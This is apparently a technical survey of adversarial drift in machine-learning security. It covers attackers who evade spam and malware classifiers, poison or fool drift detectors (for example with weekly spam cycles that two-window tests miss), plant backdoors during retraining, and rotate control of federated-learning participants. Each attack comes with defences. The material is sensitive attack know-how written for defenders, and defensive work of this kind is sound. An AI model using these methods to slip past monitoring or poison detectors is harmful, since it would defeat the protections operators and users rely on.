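| Monitor uncertain inputs | 72.1 | 0 | 61.3 | 1 |
| Hidden features, same split kept | 91.2 | 3.5 | 92.2 | 6 |
| Hidden features, new split after each attack | 93.6 | 2.5 | 93.9 | 5 |

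The third method raises an alarm when more inputs than usual fall in the region where the classifier is unsure. It missed every attack in the first test because the attacker avoided that region. Monitoring the hidden features detected all of these attacks and came within a few points of the ideal case, in which every label arrives immediately.

Disagreement between models also helps to decide which inputs to label when attacks are rare. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on a stream of artificial data with 5 per cent malicious inputs, where experts labelled only 25 of the 500 inputs collected after an alarm. When up to half of the 25 came from inputs on which the models disagreed, 48 per cent of the labelled inputs were malicious, compared with 4 per cent when the inputs were chosen at random. The F1 score over the whole stream was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for the random choice.

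The design reduces accuracy somewhat, because the filter uses only part of the available information. On the phishing data, a classifier with all the features was right 96.3 per cent of the time, while the weaker of two classifiers that each used half the features was right 92.1 per cent of the time. On a collection of spam, the loss was only 0.3 percentage points. Hiding 10 per cent of the features caused false alarms on two of the four datasets, and Sethi and Kantardzic recommend hiding between 25 and 50 per cent of the important features.

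The legitimate data never changed in these simulations, so they don't show how often genuine drift would set off the alarm, although the labels in step 5 should prevent unnecessary retraining. The attacker also used the same method throughout. Rivas and Piplai report in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that retraining copes with attackers who change gradually or predictably but often does worse against coordinated or deliberately varied ones.

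### If the attacker learns the hidden features

The operator has to decide after each attack whether to keep the same split. A new split accounts for which features have become more useful, and it raised accuracy by about two points on average. But it also moves some hidden features into the prediction model, where an attacker can probe them. If the operator split the features at random each time, only about 3 per cent would have stayed hidden through five versions of the filter.

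Sethi and Kantardzic warn that an attacker could combine information from several rounds to imitate legitimate data on all the features. They had found no documented case, but they recommend keeping the old split for as long as it is accurate enough. Their simulated attacker didn't carry information from one round to the next, so the higher accuracy of the new splits doesn't account for this risk.

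An attacker may not need to probe. A spammer who copies a genuine newsletter and replaces one link imitates most of its features without knowing which ones matter. The prediction and detection models would then agree that the email is valid, so disagreement between them wouldn't rise. The defence works best with hidden features that are hard to imitate, such as a long history of correspondence between sender and recipient. Attackers can also target the monitoring by imitating or hiding genuine drift.

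### Do older models become easier to evade?

Natural drift may also help attackers if a model becomes easier to fool as its training data age. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (May 2026) tested this on KronoDroid, a dataset of Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The dataset contains about 78,000 apps run on real devices and 64,000 run on an emulator. The study used 166 static features, such as the permissions an app requests, and 288 dynamic features, which count the calls an app makes to the operating system while it runs.

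The study trained seven classifiers: two based on decision trees, one that compares each app with its nearest neighbours, and four neural networks. It tested them in three ways:

- on other apps from the year they were trained on
- on apps from later years, without updates
- on apps from later years, after retraining on all data up to a given year

To attack the seven classifiers, the study trained a logistic regression as a simple substitute model and calculated which small changes to an app's features would most increase the substitute's error. It then tested the classifiers on the altered features. After the study removed impossible values, such as half a permission, an attack changed four or five features on average. A second attack method never succeeded, but this isn't evidence that the classifiers were robust, because removing impossible values undid almost all of the method's changes.

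Average accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Features | Clean, trained on one year | Clean, cumulative retraining | Attacked, trained on one year | Attacked, cumulative retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | 80.7 | 82.7 | 49.8 | 56.3 |
| Static, real devices | 86.1 | 87.4 | 59.6 | 61.5 |
| Dynamic, emulator | 74.3 | 60.5 | 72.8 | 57.2 |
| Dynamic, real devices | 78.2 | 69.3 | 77.3 | 66.6 |

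Without updates, accuracy under attack was 10 to 18 points lower than in same-year tests, and it fell further as the gap in years grew (rank correlation 0.56 to 0.76). For static features, accuracy under attack fell faster than clean accuracy in several cases, so ordinary ageing doesn't explain the whole decline. For dynamic features without updates, the attack changed fewer than 1 per cent of correct verdicts, and nearly all the errors also occurred on clean data.

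Retraining on all earlier data helped with static features. On the emulator, it reduced the loss relative to same-year tests from 10.5 points to 3.6. With dynamic features, retraining lowered accuracy both with and without attacks. The study suggests that old samples can make it harder for a model to adapt to recent apps. But with static features on real devices, training on only the latest three years gave an accuracy of 53.0 per cent under attack, the lowest of all the methods tested.

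Accuracy under attack and the attack's success rate can also lead to different conclusions. For static features on the emulator, retraining raised accuracy under attack, but the share of correct verdicts that the attack reversed also rose, from 22 to 26 per cent. The figures aren't exactly consistent. The table shows a 31-point drop in accuracy for models without updates, which reversing 22 per cent of correct verdicts can't by itself produce. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing training methods than for measuring the damage an attack would do.

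The attacks changed lists of numbers rather than actual apps, so some of the altered lists may not correspond to an app that can be installed and still do what its author wants. An attacker who queried the real classifier instead of a substitute might do more damage. The drift in the data came from ordinary changes in apps and malware over the years, and the artificial attacks had no effect on later data. The study therefore measures how natural drift affects vulnerability to evasion, but not how attackers and a retrained model change in response to each other.

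### How much malware drift is deliberate

Some malware developers respond to detectors. *Trident* (2026) cites research that found developers often submit early versions of their malware to public scanning services such as VirusTotal, then modify the code until no scanner detects it. This is a best response to many scanners at once, and the changes may affect a classifier that the developer has never tested.

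Malware also changes for reasons unrelated to detection. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes three kinds of malware evolution from earlier work by Singh and colleagues. Natural evolution comes from fixing bugs and adding functions, environmental evolution from new compilers and software libraries, and polymorphic evolution from techniques meant to avoid detection, such as encryption. All three can change the same features.

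In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes of drift in a well-known collection of Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained one classifier on the first six months. For each later month, they trained a second classifier on the same data plus half of that month's apps, and compared the two on the other half. Malware that only the second classifier caught pointed to something new in that month. A third classifier, trained with the new malware but not the new harmless apps, did almost as well as the second, so changes in harmless apps explained little of the first classifier's decline.

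Two malware families, Dnotua and Airpush, accounted for much of the drop in performance. Dnotua didn't appear in the first six months and became common only in the third year. When Chow and colleagues added some Dnotua samples to the original training data, performance stayed much higher. Airpush was there from the start but changed, so a classifier trained on its early samples caught only 51 per cent of the later ones. The figure was 37 per cent for Kuguo, 84 per cent for Dowgin and 100 per cent for Revmob, whose samples kept referring to the same web addresses. A classifier trained on Dnotua samples from the first six months in which the family was common caught 99 per cent of the later ones.

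The arrival of a new malware family lowers a detector's accuracy, but this is drift by evasion only if the family's developers were reacting to a detector. The motive is unclear even for the changes in Airpush. The features that became important for recognising it included the addresses of Google's app store and of a common tool for tracking website visitors, which its developers could have added for business reasons. Chow and colleagues, who analysed only the five largest of 177 families, conclude that the drift may come from real changes in malware, from the way the dataset represents apps, or from both.

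Changes in features are similarly ambiguous evidence of evasion. *Is It Overkill?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) retrained an Android malware detector every month from 2015 to 2021. The number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million over that time. Yet a detector restricted to 20,000 features from the first three months of 2015 did as well as one that could adopt new features each month. A detector that was not retrained therefore declined mainly because the frequency of familiar features changed. Evasion could cause such changes, but so could a shift in which kinds of malware were popular.

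On a second dataset, of Windows programs, the F1 score of a detector that was not updated fell by 17 per cent in early 2018. Chen and colleagues note that the dataset's creators had deliberately put harder-to-detect malware in the 2018 data, so at least part of the apparent drift came from the choice of samples.

These studies establish that malicious data change more than harmless data, and that the changes reduce accuracy. They don't establish that the changes depend on the deployed classifier, which distinguishes drift caused by evasion from other drift. Testing this would require knowing what the same malware authors would have written against a different detector. Researchers could gather partial evidence by checking whether malware changes soon after detectors are updated, and whether it changes less when only the operating system is updated.

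### The case against waiting for drift

Retraining after an alarm leaves a period in which the attack succeeds. In the first of Sethi and Kantardzic's tests, the system collected 500 inputs for labelling after each alarm. Half were malicious, so the old model received about 250 more attack inputs before it was updated. The delay would be longer if experts needed days to supply the labels.

*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, September 2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, argues that a defender who waits to measure drift will always respond too late. Attackers adopt new tools as soon as they can get them, change tactics because security teams are tracking them, and choose when to change. Legitimate traffic changes at the same time, which makes the attackers' changes harder to recognise.

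Michel and colleagues propose selecting features before training the model, choosing those likely to stay useful. They score each feature's stability by combining how much its distribution changes from one period to the next with how far it has moved from its starting point. The second measure is necessary because a feature that drifts slowly in one direction changes little in any single period but a lot in total. The candidate features include measures of which machines communicate with each other. An attacker who scans a network for weaknesses has to make connections that would not otherwise exist, whatever software they use.

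They tested this on UGR16, a network traffic dataset, with models that received no updates. By the last test period, the stable features scored 0.60 on the paper's measure of how much detection performance remained. Features based on groups of connected machines, but chosen without regard to stability, scored 0.52, and basic traffic features scored 0.38. Choosing stable features in advance therefore slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

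A feature may also have stayed stable partly because detectors weren't using it. Once they do, attackers have a reason to change it, and how far they go depends on how much time and money the change takes, as in the threshold example. Someone scanning a network has to contact many machines, but can do so more slowly or from several addresses. Recorded traffic can't show how many attackers would accept the extra time and expense.

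## Attackers that imitate or hide genuine change

Many operators retrain a model only when a monitor indicates that the data have changed. An attacker can feed in false data that look like a change, so that the operator updates a model that should have been left alone. Attackers can also change their behaviour in ways the monitor doesn't detect, so that an outdated model stays in use. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that most such monitors are designed as if drift were independent of the deployed classifier, which leaves them open to manipulation.

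### How drift detectors work

A drift detector is a monitor that signals when recent data differ enough from older data to call for an update or an inspection. One common type tracks the model's error rate. Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced a standard example, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). After i examples with an error rate of p_i, DDM calculates the standard deviation

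s_i = √(p_i·(1 − p_i)/i)

and stores the values p_min and s_min from the point where p_i + s_i was lowest. If the data are stationary, the error rate should fall as the model learns, so a clear rise suggests a change. DDM has two thresholds:

- *Warning:* when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2·s_min, DDM starts to store the incoming examples.
- *Drift:* when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 3·s_min, a new model, trained only on the stored examples, replaces the old one.

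If the error rate drops again after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a spam filter has misjudged 50 of its first 1,000 emails, its lowest error rate so far. Then p_min is 0.05 and s_min is about 0.007. If the error rate on new mail jumps to 20 per cent, the warning comes after about 47 emails and the drift signal after about 98. The new filter starts with only the 50 or so emails that arrived between the warning and the drift signal.

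DDM counts an error whenever the filter's verdict differs from the reported label. If the mail hasn't changed but an attacker files about 15 false reports on those 98 emails, DDM still signals drift. The new filter then learns from about 50 emails, about eight of which have false labels.

In tests on artificial streams without attacks, DDM cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1 to 0.2 per cent in one case but made little difference to a simple linear model. It raised no alarm on census data from a single point in time, which should have contained no drift.

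A second type of detector compares an older reference window of data with a current one. Suppose 30 per cent of 1,000 older emails contain a link, compared with 36 per cent of the latest 1,000. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would occur only about 0.4 per cent of the time, so the detector might raise an alarm. If the detector compares only the emails, false reports can't trigger it, but it also misses changes that affect only the labels.

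Window length affects how quickly the detector responds. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which adjusts its window to the rate of change in the data and has proven limits on false alarms and missed changes.

### Drift by poisoning

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) uses "adversarial drift" for a form of poisoning, not evasion, in which an attacker injects false data into a stream to disrupt the learner's adaptation.

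Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of attack. In an instance-based attack, the attacker inserts isolated false examples, such as emails with the wrong label. In a concept-based attack, the false examples form a coherent pattern, as when hundreds of accounts report every email from one shop as spam. Methods that look for outliers may catch some isolated examples, but a coherent group looks like a new kind of data. The attacker needs to know more about the genuine data to create a coherent group than to insert isolated examples.

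Such attacks can do three kinds of harm:

- *Needless adaptation.* During a stable period, false data cause an alarm and the learner replaces a good model with a worse one. Retraining also uses up time and computing power.
- *Blocked adaptation.* During a real change, false data contradict the new pattern. If 300 users report a newsletter they no longer want and an attacker files 300 reports of "not spam", the filter has no clear reason to change its verdict.
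- *Wasted labels.* Many learners ask experts to label only the examples that look most informative. False examples look informative because they seem to come from a new pattern. If an expert can label 100 emails a day and 80 of them are the attacker's, only 20 labels remain for genuine mail, even if the expert identifies every fake.

Korycki and Krawczyk state that isolated false examples don't cause false alarms. This holds for DDM if false labels make up a constant share of the data from the start, because the stored minimum then already includes them. It doesn't hold if the attack begins later, as the earlier example shows.

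### When real and false change look the same

No detector can tell a real change from a perfect imitation. Suppose some accounts at an email provider start to report a shop's newsletters as spam. Users may have lost interest in the newsletters, or they may still want them and a competitor may control the accounts filing the reports. The filter receives the same emails and reports in either case.

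The filter must therefore behave in the same way in both. Whatever verdict it gives on a newsletter is wrong in one of the two cases, since the correct label is "spam" in the first and "valid" in the second. If the newsletters make up a share d of genuine mail, the error rates in the two cases satisfy

error if the change is real + error if the change is false ≥ d.

At least one of the error rates is therefore d/2 or more, here 3 per cent. A filter that always follows the reports makes no errors on the newsletters if the change is real, but misclassifies 6 per cent of all mail if it is false. Choosing at random whether to follow them gives an expected error rate of 3 per cent in both cases. More data of the same kind don't help, because the two cases produce the same data as long as the attacker keeps up the imitation.

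An operator who thinks a real change is nine times as likely as a false one can reduce the expected error rate to 0.6 per cent by believing the reports. But attackers who learn of this policy have more reason to file false reports, so the estimate may soon be out of date.

Most definitions of drift don't help distinguish attacks from genuine change because, as Barboza (2026) notes in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, they refer to a change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels without identifying which part of the data-generating process changed. In simulated streams, drifts with different causes left different patterns in the data and in the model's predictions. An operator could look for such patterns. For example, users who lose interest in a newsletter probably also open it less often, which a competitor who files false reports may not be able to imitate.

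### Evidence that can settle the question

The operator needs information that the attacker can't falsify. One source is a set of trusted labels, for example from paid reviewers who ask recipients whether they want a message. If all the newsletters have the same correct label, a trusted label for one of them is enough. The operator doesn't have to know which emails are in dispute, because the chance that 100 randomly chosen emails include no newsletter is about 0.2 per cent.

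The model may retrain before trusted labels arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on fraud detection, warns that poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone notices it, and that monitoring alone can't prevent this. An operator could keep classifying the newsletters as before until the reviewers answer. If the change is real, the filter will then misjudge 6 per cent of mail for a few more days.

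The operator can also check reports from accounts it is sure the attacker doesn't control, which should show whether opinion has really changed. But the owners of these accounts may not be typical users, and attackers sometimes take over old accounts.

The third option is to limit the attacker's share of the data. Suppose at most a share α of the reports on the newsletters come from the attacker. If more than (1 + α)/2 of all reports call them spam, then most genuine reporters do too. With α = 0.2, this threshold is 60 per cent, and if fewer than 40 per cent of reports call them spam, most genuine reporters consider them valid. Between 40 and 60 per cent, the majority view among genuine reporters depends on which reports the attacker submitted.

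### False reports to Gmail

Against false "not spam" reports like those that spammers filed with Gmail, Bursztein recommends three defences:

- *Limits on each user's influence.* No small group of users or internet addresses should supply a large part of the training data. The operator can cap the number of examples per user or give each further report less weight.
- *Comparison with the previous model.* Before release, the operator runs the old and new classifiers on the same traffic to see how much has changed.
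- *A "golden dataset".* A new classifier must correctly judge a curated set of attacks and ordinary content before it goes into use.

The first limits the attacker's share. Suppose genuine users file a million reports a day and an attacker has 2,000 accounts. If each account files 500 reports, half of all reports are false. A limit of five reports per account cuts the attacker's share to about 1 per cent, as long as few genuine users reach it.

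Comparing the new filter with the old model reveals a large change in verdicts but not whether the change is right, since a filter that has correctly followed real drift will also give different verdicts. The golden dataset provides trusted labels, but they can go out of date. If it still labels the shop's newsletters as valid after users have lost interest, it will block a correct update.

Bursztein also warns against letting reports lead directly to penalties. The operator should first assess whether the reports are genuine and combine them with other evidence. Even obviously fake support for a piece of content doesn't show that its owner arranged it, because attackers sometimes promote legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users punished.

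The Gmail case is weak evidence about how well these defences work, because Bursztein doesn't say how many reports were false, how much the false ones changed the filter or how much each defence helped.

### Are attacks a periodic minority?

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish real drift from false drift by assuming that real drift becomes increasingly prominent as the stream continues, whereas attacks may be periodic and usually make up a small part of the data. Both parts of this assumption can be wrong.

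Genuine changes can also be brief or periodic, like the mail that arrives every tax season. An attacker can keep going for months, especially if the attack needs few examples. The repeated campaigns against Gmail fit the idea of periodic attacks, but an attacker who knows that a detector treats persistent changes as genuine has a reason to prolong the attack.

An attacker can also succeed with a small share of the data, as in the dictionary attack by Nelson and colleagues. False data that is rare overall can still dominate one part of the stream. Suppose an attacker files 10,000 of a million daily reports, and genuine users file only 2,000 about a certain newsletter. The attacker can supply 83 per cent of the reports about that newsletter if all its reports are about it. A limit on the attacker's share therefore has to hold for each kind of email separately.

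### A detector designed to resist poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of the data. It works in four steps:

1. The network compresses each new example, including its label, and tries to reconstruct it. The distance between the original and the reconstruction is the reconstruction error, which is large for unfamiliar data.
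2. The detector averages this error over a batch of 25 to 100 examples.
3. It fits a straight line to the recent averages to find their trend.
4. It tests whether the trend up to one batch helps to predict the trend up to the next. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.

The network itself learns from the stream, so an attacker could gradually teach it that false data are normal. Two changes to its training are meant to prevent this. A "robust gradient" reduces the influence of examples with extreme errors, which should help against isolated false examples. A "robust energy function" includes a model of noise and switches off inputs that appear corrupted, which should help against groups of false examples.

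To measure robustness, Korycki and Krawczyk define the relative loss at attack level l as

(M_0 − M_l) / M_0,

where M_0 is the classifier's performance on clean data and M_l its performance under attack. If accuracy falls from 90 to 72 per cent, the loss is 0.2. They then combine the losses at all levels into one score.

The printed formula can't produce the paper's scores. It multiplies the losses by weights that add up to 1 and then also divides by the number of levels. With five levels, the result can't exceed 0.2, and lower would be better. The reported scores go up to 0.95, and the paper treats the highest as the best. They may represent the share of performance that remained, but the paper doesn't explain this, so they are useful mainly for comparing detectors. The *Lukasz Korycki* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists a two-page correction to the journal version from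 2024.

The experiments used 12 streams of between 1 and 9.6 million examples, six of them artificial and six real. For the instance-based attack, Korycki and Krawczyk gave 5 to 25 per cent of the examples a random wrong label. For the concept-based attack, they inserted between 10 and 100 false concepts of 250 examples each. They compared their detector with five others, all paired with the same type of classifier. The table gives average scores over the 12 streams for their detector and for the strongest and weakest of the others:

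| Attack | Robust detector | Strongest rival | Weakest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated false labels | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| False concepts | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Isolated false labels, 5–30% of data labelled | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| False concepts, 5–30% of data labelled | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The robust detector had the best score on every stream. Each protection helped mainly against the attack it was designed for. The robust gradient alone raised the average score over fully and sparsely labelled data from 0.58 to 0.71 against isolated labels, and the robust energy function alone raised the average from 0.35 to 0.60 against false concepts. With both protections, the averages were 0.76 against isolated labels and 0.70 against false concepts.

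With many false concepts in the stream, the classifiers paired with the other detectors did worse than random guessing. This is surprisingly severe, because even 100 false concepts amount to only 25,000 examples, or 2.5 per cent of the shortest streams.

These attacks also satisfied the assumption that false data are a minority, so the experiments don't show how the detector would perform if an attacker supplied most of the data about one kind of example. The false concepts didn't copy a plausible real change either. If a false concept copied a real change perfectly, the detector would have to accept both or reject both.

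### Do alarms coincide with poisoning?

An alarm would be more useful if it indicated which data were false. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang tested whether alarms do this in *Online AutoML* (October 2026), using traffic from a network of internet-connected devices. They trained five kinds of classifier on a stream in which they replaced labels at random or added noise to the features. They recorded the alarms of EDDM, a relative of DDM that monitors the distance between the model's errors.

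Alarms almost never coincided with poisoned examples. Only one of 24 did in the case with the most alarms, and none did when the attack changed labels.

The lack of matches between EDDM's alarms and the poisoned examples seems to result from the way matches were counted, so it doesn't show that EDDM can't detect poisoning. In the case with 24 alarms, 40 per cent of the training examples were poisoned, so alarms at random positions in that data would have hit about ten of them. When every training example had a false label, any alarm in that data would have matched, yet there were still no matches. The alarms and the poisoned examples may therefore have come from different parts of the data. Requiring an exact match is also a poor criterion, because these detectors respond to a series of errors and an alarm can come well after the examples that caused it.

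The number of alarms was no better guide to whether an attack was under way:

| Classifier and attack | No poisoning | 40% poisoned | All poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree, false labels | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Leveraging Bagging, false labels | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Leveraging Bagging, noise | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Streaming Random Patches, false labels | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Streaming Random Patches, noise | 13 | 1 | 0 |

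Leveraging Bagging and Streaming Random Patches each combine many trees. In the last two rows, the same classifier produced two alarms in one test and 13 in the other before any poisoning, so differences between runs can be as large as the apparent effect of an attack. The single tree's accuracy was 94.2 per cent with clean data and 5.8 per cent when all labels were false, which is what a classifier would get if it gave every item the same label. Its alarms probably reflect the order in which rare items appeared in the stream.

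A model that triggers few drift alarms may still perform poorly. *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary classifiers with versions also trained on altered inputs. Two of these versions triggered fewer alarms than the ordinary ones, but their accuracy over the stream was lower and less steady. The drift detector EDDM looks for a change in the spacing of errors, so it may raise no alarm if a model makes frequent errors throughout.

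### Changes that two-window detectors miss

Attackers who want an outdated model to stay in use need to keep the drift detector from raising an alarm. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that, with so much data that chance plays no role, a two-window detector misses a change exactly when the two windows in every pair it compares have the same average distribution.

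Suppose a detector compares the last seven days with the seven days before, and each week a spammer uses one template from Monday to Wednesday and another from Thursday to Sunday. Every seven-day window then contains three days of the first template and four of the second, so the detector finds no difference, no matter how sensitive its statistical test is.

The changes that go undetected depend on the reference window. If the current window has length l and both windows are updated continuously, they are:

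| Reference window | Undetected changes |
|---|---|
| The preceding period of length l | Those that repeat exactly with period l |
| A fixed initial period | Those that later repeat with period l and have the same average as the initial period |
| All earlier data | Those within an initial period, if the data then stay constant at that period's average |

A detector that checks only at the end of each block of data can also miss a change that starts and ends within a block.

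In an experiment with streams of 1,000 items, Hinder and colleagues compared windows of 100 items and recorded the smallest p-value in each stream. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed, so a value near zero is evidence of drift. For a stream that repeated every 100 items, most of the smallest p-values were between 0.27 and 0.39 with two sliding windows, and between 0.28 and 0.63 with a fixed reference window of 100 items. With a fixed reference window of 150 items, they were 0.00. Whether the test detected the change therefore depended on the length of the reference window. All results but one matched the theory.

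Combining detectors catches more changes, because an attacker has to fool them all. If one detector uses seven-day sliding windows and another uses five-day ones, only changes that repeat every day escape both. Detectors that look for any change within a single window don't have this weakness.

A detector that tests each feature separately can't detect a change in how features occur together. Suppose half of all emails contain the word "invoice" and half have an attachment, at first independently. If the word and the attachment later always occur together, each is still present in half of all emails, so the detector finds no change.

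The same theory can help an operator ignore expected changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network using its pressure readings, which vary with demand. With one-day windows they got alarms at weekends, but with one-week windows they mainly detected the leak. In a spam filter, however, one-week windows would also hide the spammer's weekly cycle.

Such attacks have limits. If the spammer starts the weekly cycle while the detector is running, the mix of emails changes once, which the detector can notice. A filter trained on a whole week's mail has also seen both templates. The spammer gains most if the filter learns only from the last few days, or if the correct verdict on the same email depends on the day. Hinder and colleagues add that these undetected streams may be numerically unstable, so small deviations from the exact pattern could reveal them.

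### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

Some drift detectors examine single items instead of whole windows, and select those least like the training data for human inspection. An attacker then has to fool the classifier without making the item look unusual. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested how well attacks on malware classifiers do this. In most of their tests, analysts inspected the 500 most unusual programs, about 8 per cent of one month's Windows programs or 12 per cent of the Android apps. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and it wasn't among those 500.

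The attacker knew a tenth of the training data, used it to build substitute models, and looked for a single set of feature changes that would disguise malware in general. The changes could only add to a program, since removing parts might break it. Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone, and on the Windows data the success rate rose from 78 per cent with small changes to 100 per cent with large ones.

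This pattern could reverse with CADE, a detector that compresses each program into a few numbers and measures its distance from the centre of each class. Once the changes passed a certain size, making them larger lowered the overall success rate, because they produced combinations of features unlike anything in the training data. The classifier still labelled the malware harmless, but CADE placed it far from the centre of the harmless programs and selected it for inspection. The success rate fell fastest when the attacker had chosen the changes using only a substitute for the classifier.

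A second detector, Transcendent, measures how far a program lies from the boundary between malware and harmless software. Large changes often moved malware far across this boundary, where it looked like a typical harmless program. An attack that CADE would flag could therefore get past Transcendent.

Here the attacker planted a backdoor by adding correctly labelled harmless programs that contained the trigger to the training data. On the Windows data, 100 of these programs gave the attack a 100 per cent success rate against the classifier alone. With CADE, however, adding more poisoned programs sometimes lowered the overall success rate. According to Yang and colleagues, the detector has to compress the poisoned programs so that it can still reconstruct each one, and there isn't enough room for them all near the centre of the harmless class, so it moves programs with the trigger further out.

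Measurements of this distance only partly support the explanation. In one test with a small version of the detector's network, the average distance of the disguised malware from the centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned programs increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger network, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. On the Android data, though, it rose even with the larger network.

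The attacker in these experiments chose changes using a substitute for either the classifier or the detector, but never both at once. An attacker who optimised against both might avoid the changes that backfired. The poisoning tests also assumed that every program added during retraining came from the attacker. A real operator would also add genuine new programs, which could strengthen or weaken the effect.

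## Attackers that change which participants they control

When many organisations train one model together, the operator knows who sent each update and can keep a record on every participant. How much that record helps depends on whether the attacker keeps control of the same participants.

Suppose ten companies train a shared spam filter without showing each other their mail. In each round, a central server sends out the filter's current word weights. Each company uses a small batch of its own mail to propose changes to the weights, and the server updates the filter with the average of the ten proposals. A single company can ruin the update. If nine propose raising the weight of "invoice" by 1 and the tenth proposes lowering it by 1,000, the average change is about −99.

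Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through a fault or on purpose. The name comes from the "Byzantine generals problem", which Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed in 1982. The usual defence, which needs a majority of participants to be honest, is robust aggregation. It replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme values can't dominate, such as the median.

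### Fixed and moving control

Most research on Byzantine participants assumes that the same ones are bad throughout. The idea of a moving attacker comes from cryptography. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) describes an adversary that spreads through a network like a virus. It can infect up to a constant fraction of the machines in any one round, but it may eventually reach all of them. Such an attacker could control companies 1 and 2 on Monday, 3 and 4 on Tuesday, and so on, until by Friday it had controlled all ten, even though eight were honest on any given day.

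Ostrovsky and Yung also assume that infected machines are detected as fast as new infections occur. A server that trains a model usually gets no signal when a participant comes under the attacker's control or recovers.

*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017), an early paper on learning, also limits the number of faulty machines in each iteration. Later work mostly keeps the set of faulty machines fixed across rounds, which lets the server use evidence from earlier rounds.

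### How a record exposes a fixed set

An attacker can still shift the median because honest proposals differ. Suppose the correct change to a weight is 1, and honest proposals vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. If two of the ten companies send very low numbers, the median falls to about 0.69 on average. They can do this in every round, so the error doesn't average out over time.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that every method that ignores which participant sent what in earlier rounds can be left with an error of order δ·σ²/μ, however long training lasts. Here δ is the share of bad participants, σ² is the variance of honest proposals, and μ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum.

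Their remedy is momentum. Each participant sends a running average of its proposals,

m_t = (1 − α)·m_{t−1} + α·g_t,

where g_t is its latest proposal. This covers roughly the last 1/α rounds. Honest noise largely cancels out over that time, whereas a steady push in one direction does not, so it becomes visible. Combined with a suitable robust rule, momentum makes the error shrink towards zero as training continues.

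### Ten participants, two bad at a time

Now suppose that bad companies lower each of their proposals by 1, which is small enough to hide in the noise of a single round. In one case, companies 1 and 2 are always bad. In the other, control rotates through five pairs, so every company is bad in 20 of 100 rounds. The average proposals over those 100 rounds, each accurate to within about 0.1, are:

| | Companies 1 and 2 | The other eight | Median of the ten averages |
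|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pair | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Rotating pairs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

We can identify the pair from the record if it stays fixed, but if it rotates, all ten companies look alike. A longer record doesn't help, because after 10,000 rounds the averages are accurate to within about 0.01 and are all still close to 0.8.

The server could see much the same proposals if every participant were honest and the correct change were 0.8, with proposals centred on 1 in four cases out of five and on 0 in the fifth, so it again faces the problem of telling real change from false. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that no method can converge to the optimum if a different set of participants can be bad in every round. Their theorem requires at least 4·(1 + log t) bad participants after t rounds, or about 32 for a thousand rounds, so it doesn't formally cover the case of two bad participants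 in ten. They suggest registering all participants in advance to stop attackers from posing as someone else, but an attacker could still take over a registered company's server.

Attacking only some of the time is less effective than rotation. *FLARE* (2025) simulates attackers who behave honestly 70 per cent of the time to evade history-based defences. If companies 1 and 2 did this, their averages would be 0.7 after 100 rounds, still about three standard errors below the honest value.

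Momentum can also help an attacker that rotates. Suppose α is 0.01 and each pair is bad for 20 rounds. The first pair pushes its running averages off by a large amount v and holds them there. When the attacker moves on, the two companies send honest proposals again, but the error in their averages shrinks by only 1 per cent per round. By the start of the third turn, six of the ten averages are badly off, so the accurate ones are no longer a majority, even though only two companies are bad at a time. The first pair's averages are still off by about 0.45·v when its next turn starts, 80 rounds after its last one ended.

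*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) introduces this attack for three participants, with the attacker controlling one at a time, and proves that every running average stays off by at least 0.48·v. No aggregation rule can correct an error that all participants share, and the attacker can make v arbitrarily large. In a 3,000-round simulation with α = 0.005, 45 switches were enough to keep the model away from the optimum.

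### Using many proposals within one round

Dorfman and colleagues replace the long record with repeated measurements inside a single round. Their method, DynaBRO, works as follows:

1. The server draws a number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Each participant calculates 2^J proposals for the current model, each from fresh data.
2. The server forms three estimates with a robust rule: g_0 from one proposal per participant, g_{J−1} from the average of half of them, and g_J from the average of all.
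3. It updates the model with g_0 + 2^J·(g_J − g_{J−1}).
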